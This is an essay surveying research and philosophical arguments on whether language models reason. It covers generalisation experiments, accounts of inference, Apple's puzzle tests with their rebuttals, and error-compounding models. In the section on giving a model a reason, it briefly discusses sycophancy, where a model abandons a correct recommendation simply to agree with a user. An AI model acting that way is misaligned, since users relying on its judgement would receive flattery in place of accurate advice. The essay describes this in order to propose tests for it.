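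The results better support a narrower conclusion. If every string in the training data has four letters, nothing in the data indicates that a string may have five. Marcus's networks had the same problem with the last binary digit. The models handled new lengths better when Zhao and colleagues varied the effective length of the training text. Adding a tiny proportion of the missing combinations, about 0.015%, also quickly fixed the failures on them. The two larger models had just been trained for 24,000 steps on puzzles of a fixed form, which could itself have taught them a rigid template.

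### Borrowing length from a related task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that a model can handle longer problems in a task than it was trained on if it was also trained on a related task at the greater length. Small six-layer models trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer sums. Cai and colleagues also trained models on addition together with two of its parts, adding digits without carrying and marking where a carry occurs, both at up to 32 digits. Some of these models could do full addition well beyond 16 digits, often to about the length used in training on the parts.

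The benefit disappeared when the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers, so handling longer text was not enough on its own. The effect was also unreliable. Cai and colleagues ran each experiment from five random starting points with the same data, and the results varied considerably.

Cai and colleagues found something similar in SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters whose developers had published copies saved at different stages of its original training on ordinary text and code. The researchers gave each copy the same further training on short sums and small mazes. Copies from later stages did better on longer sums and larger mazes, although the model could hardly do the sums before this further training and the maze symbols were new to it. The broad original training seems to have given the model something reusable, which a model trained only on four-letter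 puzzles would lack.

### Deeper problems and new surroundings

A problem can be unfamiliar because it needs more steps or because familiar steps appear in a new setting. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the two separately. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. They could add more calculations to a problem, or keep the calculations and change the zoo to a school. They marked an answer correct only if every step was also correct.

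To test longer chains, the researchers first trained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning and checked whether a model could solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at all. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised success on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce these gains.

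The results were different for new settings. If the first stage of training contained no examples from the second setting, or only 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. With 1%, success rose by up to 60 points, even though those examples involved only the simplest calculations. But 1% of this training data is around 100 million tokens, and half of the reinforcement learning problems also came from the second setting. The experiment therefore shows how little early exposure a model needs to learn a new setting later, but not that it can handle one without any preparation.

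Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the slightly harder problems before reinforcement learning. For the same amount of computing, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Their results help explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Reinforcement learning did so in these experiments, but only near the limit of what the model could already do.

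### What small models can show about large ones

Small models are useful because researchers know what was in their training data. The letter puzzles show that a model can write a correct step and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it, so fluent steps alone are weak evidence of reasoning in a model of any size. They also show that adding parameters doesn't fix the problem if the training data stays equally narrow.

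They can't show that the leading models have the same limits, because those models differ in the variety of their training data as well as in size. The SmolLM result suggests that variety matters. Individual examples of failure also become outdated quickly. Zhao and colleagues illustrated their argument with a Gemini model that worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports a later test of the same question, which GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong.

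More recent models have gone much further. They have solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions cannot have been in the training data. It is harder to establish whether they did so by combining familiar methods, but human mathematicians also work largely that way.

### Was the loan applicant outside the data?

In the loan case, the hull would be useless for warning that the model may be wrong. A new file with a hundred facts would almost certainly lie outside the hull of past files, whether or not the model judges it correctly.

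There may not have been any distribution shift either. If people with irregular work are as rare among the bank's applicants as they were in the vendor's data, the two distributions may match, and the model's average error will be about the same as in the test. But the applicant belongs to a group with few training examples, so the model's accuracy in this case depends on how many similar cases the data held and whether the patterns learned from everyone else hold for this group. A month without income may be a warning sign for a salaried worker but normal for a seasonal one. If such people are much more common among the bank's applicants than in the vendor's data, there is also a distribution shift, and mistakes will be more frequent.

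If the bank had trained the credit scorer itself, it could have looked for the problem directly by applying Bonnasse-Gahot's finding: measuring how close each new file was to the training files and sending isolated ones to an experienced officer. This would not catch every error, because an applicant whose file resembles those of past borrowers can still differ in something the file leaves out.

The bank in the example bought a language model and probably can't see its training data or internal numbers, but it can still test the model from outside. Zhao and colleagues advise users to vary the task, length and format instead of relying on a test set that mirrors the training data. The bank could reorder a file, shorten it or describe the same income in different words, and see whether the recommendation changes.

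The bank could also test the model on past loans to people with irregular work. By the formula above, 30 such loans leave a margin of about 22 percentage points on the error rate, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 600 loans. The bank also knows the outcome only for loans it granted, so if it has usually refused such people, it has few loans to test the model on. The vendor was better placed to notice the problem, because it could have counted the people with irregular work in its training data before it sold the model.

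## What counts as reasoning, and do arguments in principle show that language models cannot do it?

We can't tell whether a language model reasoned about unfamiliar loan files just from whether it got them right. We also need a more exact account of reasoning than "steps that follow logically from one another". Philosophers usually start with a single step, called an inference, in which a thinker moves from premises to a conclusion. They disagree about what makes a step an inference, and some argue that no language model could make an inference.

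### Judging by behaviour

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that the average interrogator would eventually have less than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4 met that standard in a simpler version of the test, where people took it for a human at least 30% of the time.

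Other behavioural standards judge a system by the quality of its conclusions, because passing for a person is not the same as reasoning. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts a system as a general reasoner if it regularly draws reasonably good conclusions in many of the areas people reason about, such as causation, logic and mathematics, and does more than recite memorised text. This standard is deliberately low, and GPT-4 meets it. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully different from inference under uncertainty, and that researchers should measure the properties of that inference instead of debating the vague word "reasoning".

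In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now usually known as Blockhead, that would pass any test of conversation and still not be intelligent. A large team of researchers works out in advance a good reply to everything an interrogator might type, and the machine only looks the replies up. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent, which implies that intelligence depends on the process behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

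Nobody could build Blockhead, because its table of stored replies would be too large. Even if an interrogator had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, a table covering every conversation of 20 turns would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries. Millière and Buckner put the size of language models at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² parameters, so a model that converses well across so many possible conversations can't have a stored reply for each one. But it may still have a stored reply to a particular question. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest first assuming that a model is a Blockhead, then looking for evidence that it isn't.

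### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained heavily all night, and concludes that the streets are full of puddles. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, holds that this is an inference only if the person takes the rain to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition.

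The condition separates inference from association. Boghossian imagines a gloomy person who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the person isn't making an inference, because they don't regard having fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. The difference can't be that the premises of an inference really support its conclusion, since people who reason badly are still reasoning.

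Boghossian's main concern is responsibility. People are responsible for how well they reason but not for thoughts that just occur to them, which makes sense if reasoning is something they do. Boghossian means responsibility for one's beliefs, which is narrower than blame for harming someone.

The condition also explains why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the axioms of arithmetic. Without the proof, nobody can see the axioms as supporting the theorem. An engineer could build a machine that prints the theorem whenever it receives the axioms, but on Boghossian's view the machine would not have inferred anything.

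So for a language model to reason, something inside it would have to register that the premises support the conclusion, and the conclusion would have to depend on that. Writing "therefore" is not enough. The letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues show that this connection can be missing even when the written step is correct.

The Taking Condition is controversial even when applied to people. Boghossian grants that people don't notice any state of "taking" in quick inferences, such as the one about the puddles, but replies that this objection rests only on how inference feels. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge people gain by inference. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes a weaker requirement, a feeling that the conclusion follows. If that is enough, a model would need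 some internal signal that plays the same role as this feeling, but it wouldn't need a belief about its own premises.

### Following a rule built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, think that Boghossian's account leaves out fast, unconscious inferences. In one of their examples, someone absorbed in a book does not consciously notice the apartment door open and shut, but a moment later believes that a roommate is home. The person who usually comes in is the landlord, who is out of the country. An association with the sound of the door would have brought the landlord to mind, so the person reading probably inferred, without being aware of it, that the roommate was home.

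They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, followed by p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Flashing p primed them for q, but flashing q did not prime them for p. Associations tend to work in both directions, so the difference suggests that people were applying a rule of logic.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that a step is an inference if it connects thoughts with a sentence-like structure and happens because of a logical rule built into the system. A mind with the right rule moves from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". The same rule would take it from "this is a red car" to "this is a car", because the rule depends on how the parts of a thought fit together, not on what they are about. The thinker need not be aware of the rule or approve of it.

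The simple theorem prover that works out which loans need a guarantor has the structure and the rules, though Boghossian would not say that it takes its premises to support anything. A language model is a harder case because its developers build in no rules of logic, so it could follow such a rule only if training had produced it.

Test scores are weak evidence that a system has a rule in this sense, because such a rule concerns what the system would do if nothing interfered. A person can have the rule and still make many slips, and a system without it can get the same results on familiar problems. Millière and Buckner describe a test called SCAN, in which a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Early networks did badly on new combinations of familiar words, but later ones built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, had good to perfect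 scores. Millière and Buckner point out that these later networks might have learned rules for combining symbols or found another way to get the same results, and that behaviour alone can't show which.

### Judging by similarity

Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author, has a less demanding account of inference, which *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the sand, she judges the scene to be like earlier ones that went well, and attacks. Buckner regards this as a simple inference because the lioness interprets the same animal differently in different surroundings. On his account, inference is a refined kind of association and needs no formal rule.

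A language model could meet this standard fairly easily, because neural networks are good at judging similarity. In the loan case, the model would have to treat a month without income differently for salaried and seasonal workers. The bank can test for that by changing the occupation in a file and leaving the payments unchanged.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and the person copies out the symbols that the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The replies read like those of a fluent speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer only manipulates symbols by rules, as the person does. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment: Chinese room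 argument* applies this to ChatGPT, comparing its training text to a filing cabinet in the room and its probabilities to the rulebook.

A common reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if that part doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with an analogy in *Scientific American* in January 1990. Someone waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light. It would be a mistake to conclude that light can't consist of such waves, because a slow, small-scale version of a process can lack an obvious feature of the full one. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) maintains that Searle's argument still stands as a case that human thought is more than computation.

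The Churchlands' comparison shows that intuition about the room is a poor guide, but not that a program could understand. If Searle is right, his argument rules out reasoning by programs only if reasoning requires understanding. It probably does on Boghossian's account, since it is hard to see how anyone could take one claim to support another without understanding the claims. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also assume that the thoughts in an inference have meaning. Searle's argument would not affect a purely behavioural standard for reasoning.

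The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller gave a related argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the people. It manages small talk, but then the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which connects words to something outside language.

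Current language models would do well at this test. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model's training text contains a lot about bears and sticks, and many models also take in images. But useful advice about bears doesn't prove that the word "bear" means anything to the model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, and that training them to predict the next word does not rule this out.

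In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they put words together by probability without understanding them. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Floridi, Morley and colleagues take the phrase to imply that a model inherits the gaps and biases in its training data and can't tell whether its output is correct. They broadly agree with the criticism but add that models are not mere parrots, because models can combine what they have learned in new ways.

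### "It only predicts the next token"

The fact that a language model performs statistical calculations or predicts tokens doesn't by itself show that it can't reason. Sceptics often argue that it does, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings, and brain activity produces thought even though it is a collection of firing neurons. The sceptics would need evidence that a system that performs statistical calculations or predicts tokens can't also reason.

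*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) adds that users want particular tokens, and that saying a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't explain why it produces those tokens rather than others.

This reply rebuts a bad argument that language models can't reason, but it gives no good reason to think they can. A pocket calculator is also more than its lowest-level description, and few people would say that it reasons. Millière and Buckner accept this, and they argue that a model's design, size, training task and training data often aren't enough to determine what it can do, so researchers also have to study its behaviour and inner workings.

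### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, offer an argument with two premises:

- If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because its premises imply that if ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the premises entail the conclusion or make it more likely.

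Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT would not be rational, because its evidence concerns words. It would be concluding that Paris is the capital of France from the fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is". That confuses a word with the thing it names, and ChatGPT would make the same mistake nearly every time. If its conclusions were also about words, they might be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

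This depends on what a model's internal states are about. When a person sees a cat on a mat, the evidence arrives as light on the retina, but the resulting belief is about the cat. Likewise, a model trained on text might form internal states that are about France itself. Finding out whether it does requires examining its inner workings, because knowing that its input is text doesn't settle the question.

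Stoljar and Zhang argue that thinkers are rational. They ask the reader to imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to suppose that it isn't a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one. They claim only that thinkers are rational by and large, which is compatible with the ordinary biases that psychologists find in people.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject that claim. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and that making any inference, even an incorrect one, is thinking, so anything irrational thinks. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

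The rival accounts of inference all allow for bad reasoning. On Boghossian's account, someone who mistakenly takes a premise to support a conclusion has still taken it to support that conclusion. A system could also have a bad rule built in, such as one that goes from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". Buckner's lioness could misjudge how deep the sand is and get kicked.

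These examples show that a thinker can make bad inferences, perhaps many. They don't quite show that something could be a thinker if it got everything wrong, which is the case Stoljar and Zhang describe. We can recognise the student's mistake as an inference partly because the student gets other things right. If every step were wrong, we would have little reason to call the steps inferences rather than just a series of events. The examples therefore cast doubt on the claim that thinkers are mostly rational, but don't refute it. The claim that ChatGPT would be wrong nearly everywhere looks like the weaker part of the argument.

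### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate rather than reason. In association, one thought sets off another without following a rule, as "Paris" may bring "France" to mind.

They test whether a link between thoughts is an association by looking at what can break it. Someone who once vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the real cause was poison. Two kinds of conditioning can help where this information doesn't. Extinction means meeting one thing repeatedly without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times with no food and stops salivating. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the old response, for example by punishing it. If only conditioning, and not reasons, can directly change a step from one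 thought to another, the step is probably an association.

Gottlieb and colleagues then describe four ways of changing what a trained model does. One is to continue its original training on more text. Suppose a model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". After training on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it writes "peacefully" instead. They regard this change as extinction.

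Another is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If a model tells users "that's a stupid question", human raters can give such replies low scores until it stops. They call this counterconditioning because the low score works like a punishment, whether or not the model feels anything.

Users can also adjust the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a high temperature, a model that always answered "France" to "Where is Paris?" will vary its answers. Gottlieb and colleagues set temperature aside because it doesn't act on any particular step. They compare it to electrodes that make a person think of food while doing mathematics, which would disrupt both inferences and associations.

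That leaves chatting with the model, which they admit is the difficult case.

The interpretation of training is open to question. A teacher who marks down every invalid proof also changes what students do through repeated negative feedback, but the students may end up making real inferences. So the fact that conditioning can change a step doesn't show that the step is an association. Gottlieb and colleagues need the stronger claim that only conditioning can change it directly, and whether that is true depends on what happens in a chat.

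### Giving a model a reason

A model in a chat can pick up a pattern it has not been trained on. Given 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 4 → ?, it answers 9, as if it had worked out the rule 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that it shows inference, because the model's parameters stay fixed during a chat. They argue that if a model has beliefs, it stores them in its parameters, so a message can't give it a new one. On the main theories of acting for a reason, a thinker's reason has to be something the thinker believes. A message therefore can't be the reason for which a model changes its answer.

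They also consider whether a message might work rationally by directing the model's attention to different parts of the text. On the theory they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Anyone making this argument would therefore first have to show that the model makes inferences, which is the very question in dispute.

The argument about beliefs is unconvincing. Gottlieb and colleagues begin by counting both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts. A message doesn't change a model's parameters, but it does change the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. If a model has thoughts at all, its passing judgements could be in those numbers. People with severe amnesia can't store new facts for long, but they can still follow an argument and change their minds during a conversation.

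Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example of the difference between inference and association supports treating some chats as evidence of inference. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that all the yellow ones were part of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. One piece of information is enough, whereas changing an association would take retraining, through extinction or counterconditioning. Suppose the loan model recommends refusing an applicant because of three months without income. The officer types that the applicant works on a fishing boat that stays in harbour every winter, and the model changes its recommendation. Its parameters are the same as before, so it has not been retrained.

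One such change proves little, since the model may just be agreeing with the officer. Floridi and colleagues describe this tendency, called sycophancy, as putting a user's beliefs or preferences ahead of accuracy. The bank could check for it by rerunning the file with different messages. If the officer says only "I think you are wrong", or mentions that the boat is blue, the recommendation should stay the same. If the officer adds that the owner has sold the boat and the applicant has no other work, the case for refusal should get stronger. A model that passed such tests on many unfamiliar files would be changing its answers according to what the reasons support, which would count against the view that it only associates.

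A defender of that view could say that training has taught the model to associate good reasons with revised answers. But using such an association to distinguish good reasons from bad ones in new cases is much of what people mean by inference, and it would count as inference on Buckner's account. Passing the test would still not show that the model meets Boghossian's condition or follows a built-in logical rule.

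The four methods also leave out the model's own written reasoning. A reasoning model takes each step it has written as input and can change its approach in response, much as it can after a user's message. If users' messages can serve as reasons, these steps might too, provided they actually influence the answer.

### Explanations that look like reasoning

Floridi and colleagues approach the subject through abduction, which means inferring an explanation from an observation. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might suppose that it rained. That conclusion may be wrong, because a sprinkler would also explain it. A careful reasoner compares the possible explanations and looks for more evidence.

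They argue that language models produce text that looks like abduction without performing abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then name the battery as the most likely cause, as a mechanic might. On their account, the model doesn't understand cars and is reproducing the way people write about them, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause. It proposes explanations without testing them, often when the right answer would be "I don't know".

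They answer five objections. One is that comparing models to people who reason by abduction already treats the models too much like people. They reply that the likeness is only in the output, and that it is systematic because models learn from text full of human explanations. Another objection is that abduction requires knowledge of causes. They reply that text links smoke to fire, or slippery floors to falls, so many times that a model can often imitate causal reasoning without any experience of the world.

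Others might find the analysis too generous, since models often write nonsense. Floridi and colleagues agree that weaker models do, but say that coherence improves with scale and broader training data, and that nothing extraordinary has been added to the GPT series besides these. They overlook the reinforcement learning OpenAI introduced with o1, which rewards a model for correct answers, so that it no longer learns only to imitate how people write.

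High scores on reasoning tests are a more serious difficulty for them. They answer that a model may have seen many similar problems, like a student who has studied so many worked solutions that a new problem in the same format is easy, and that it may fail when the format changes. They cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless prompted to criticize them. Familiarity with similar problems may well explain many of the results they discuss, but it is a poor explanation of how OpenAI's models solved open problems in mathematics.

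The remaining objection is that the analysis may not apply to other kinds of model. Floridi and colleagues reply that GPT-5.1, then the newest in its series, was still completing text, and that its hidden reasoning was a scratchpad made of tokens. That is true, but Millière and Buckner's point about the piano applies here too, since a person's notes on paper are only ink and can still be part of how the person reasons.

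Floridi and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that an explanation can be plausible without having been verified. They suggest treating a model's explanation like the opinion of an anonymous poster on a forum, which may be right or wrong. The loan officer should therefore check the applicant's income before relying on the words "unstable income", and would have to do so even if the model did reason.

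### What each account requires

Of these arguments, only Searle's would rule out reasoning in any system that merely runs a program, and only if reasoning requires understanding. The others depend partly on how trained models work internally or behave, so evidence can count for or against them.

| Account | What a model would need | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing; *Language and Thought* | Convincing conversation, or reasonably good conclusions in many areas | Performance on varied tasks whose answers it has not memorised |
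| Block | A flexible process instead of stored replies | New questions, searches of the training data, and study of its inner workings |
| Boghossian | A state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, which leads it to draw the conclusion | Whether researchers can find such a state, and whether altering it changes the conclusion |
| Shea | Something like a feeling that the conclusion follows | Whether an internal signal tracks good inferences and affects the next step |
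| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Sentence-like internal states and a built-in logical rule | Study of its inner workings, supported by tests that keep an argument's form and change its subject |
| Buckner | Judgements of similarity that adjust to context | Tests that keep one detail the same and change its surroundings |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | Steps that reasons can change directly, and not only conditioning | Matched chats with good reasons, irrelevant facts and bare insistence |
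| Stoljar and Zhang | Mostly correct responses to its evidence | What its internal states are about, and how often its conclusions follow from them |
| Searle | Understanding, which running a program can't provide by itself | No behavioural test; the dispute is over the argument itself |

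## What do failures and successes on hard problems show?

On most of these accounts, whether models reason is partly an empirical question. The evidence people cite most often is how models do on hard problems, and it is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models could not reliably move a stack of eight disks from one peg to another. In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

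### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple work continued an older line of criticism. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed only the numbers in school word problems, which lowered models' scores. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, lowered them much further. Most of those models had no reasoning training, so the next step was to test models that had it.

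In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to test how models handle hard problems, because models may have seen exam questions in training. They noted that models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, than on the 2024 one, although people scored higher. A puzzle can also be made longer without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
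|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
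| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n |

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the attempt.

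On the easiest puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks.

Two other results seemed more damaging. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they had most of their token budget left. Giving a model the algorithm in the prompt also did not help, although following a method should be easier than discovering one.

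The second result is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Hanoi algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong around the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the models' performance depended heavily on their training data, as it did in the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues.

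### The objections and the rerun

Lawsen (2025) soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. The clearest error it found was in the River Crossing puzzle. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models as failing puzzles that cannot be solved. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs, but say the models were already failing at three pairs.

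Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room for their answers or stopped early to save space. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and even the answer for 12 disks would fit within the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that in ten-disk puzzles, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move near the beginning.

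Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. So the models could produce the right method, at least as code. This is weak evidence that they worked the method out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the solution is almost certainly in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point to defend their ban on tools.

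In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They asked for only a few moves at a time to reduce the effect of output length. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks legally back and forth without making progress.

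The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini easily handled a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, so the early failure there seems specific to the models Apple tested. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but follows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, until everyone is across. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a puzzle with a long solution can still be easy.

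### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing L moves without error is pᴸ. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
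| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but practically no ten-disk ones, so a sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning has broken down. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They interpret the drops as a sign of brittle pattern matching because they assume real reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also give the formula above, which predicts a sharp drop even when the error rate per move is small and constant.

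Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Small gains in accuracy on single steps greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931.

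They also separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Their test leaves nothing to plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. It then receives words from the dictionary and has to keep a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first word. But when these models were given one word per turn and answered without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

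When models could reason in writing and received all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Gemini's rate would make its failure at eight disks easier to explain.

### Errors that breed errors

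A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, however, because Claude's moves became less reliable as the puzzles grew. Its first mistake in the ten-disk puzzle came at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have failed a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 disks, it went wrong before move 50.

Sinha and colleagues found one possible reason. They edited the record of a conversation so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, even when it only had to update the existing total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason did not, perhaps because they worked through each turn without using their earlier answers.

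Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different mechanism. At each step a model has to draw on the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. It does this slightly imprecisely, and over a long text the small errors add up until one pushes it to the wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

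1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r at 0.0001, accuracy stays almost flat at first and then falls quickly, from 98% at length 50 to 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

They tested this on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. One was a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks, to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution. The prompt included a rule that determines each move from the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy collapsed here too and followed their curve. The simpler formula, which assumes independent errors, fitted the data poorly.

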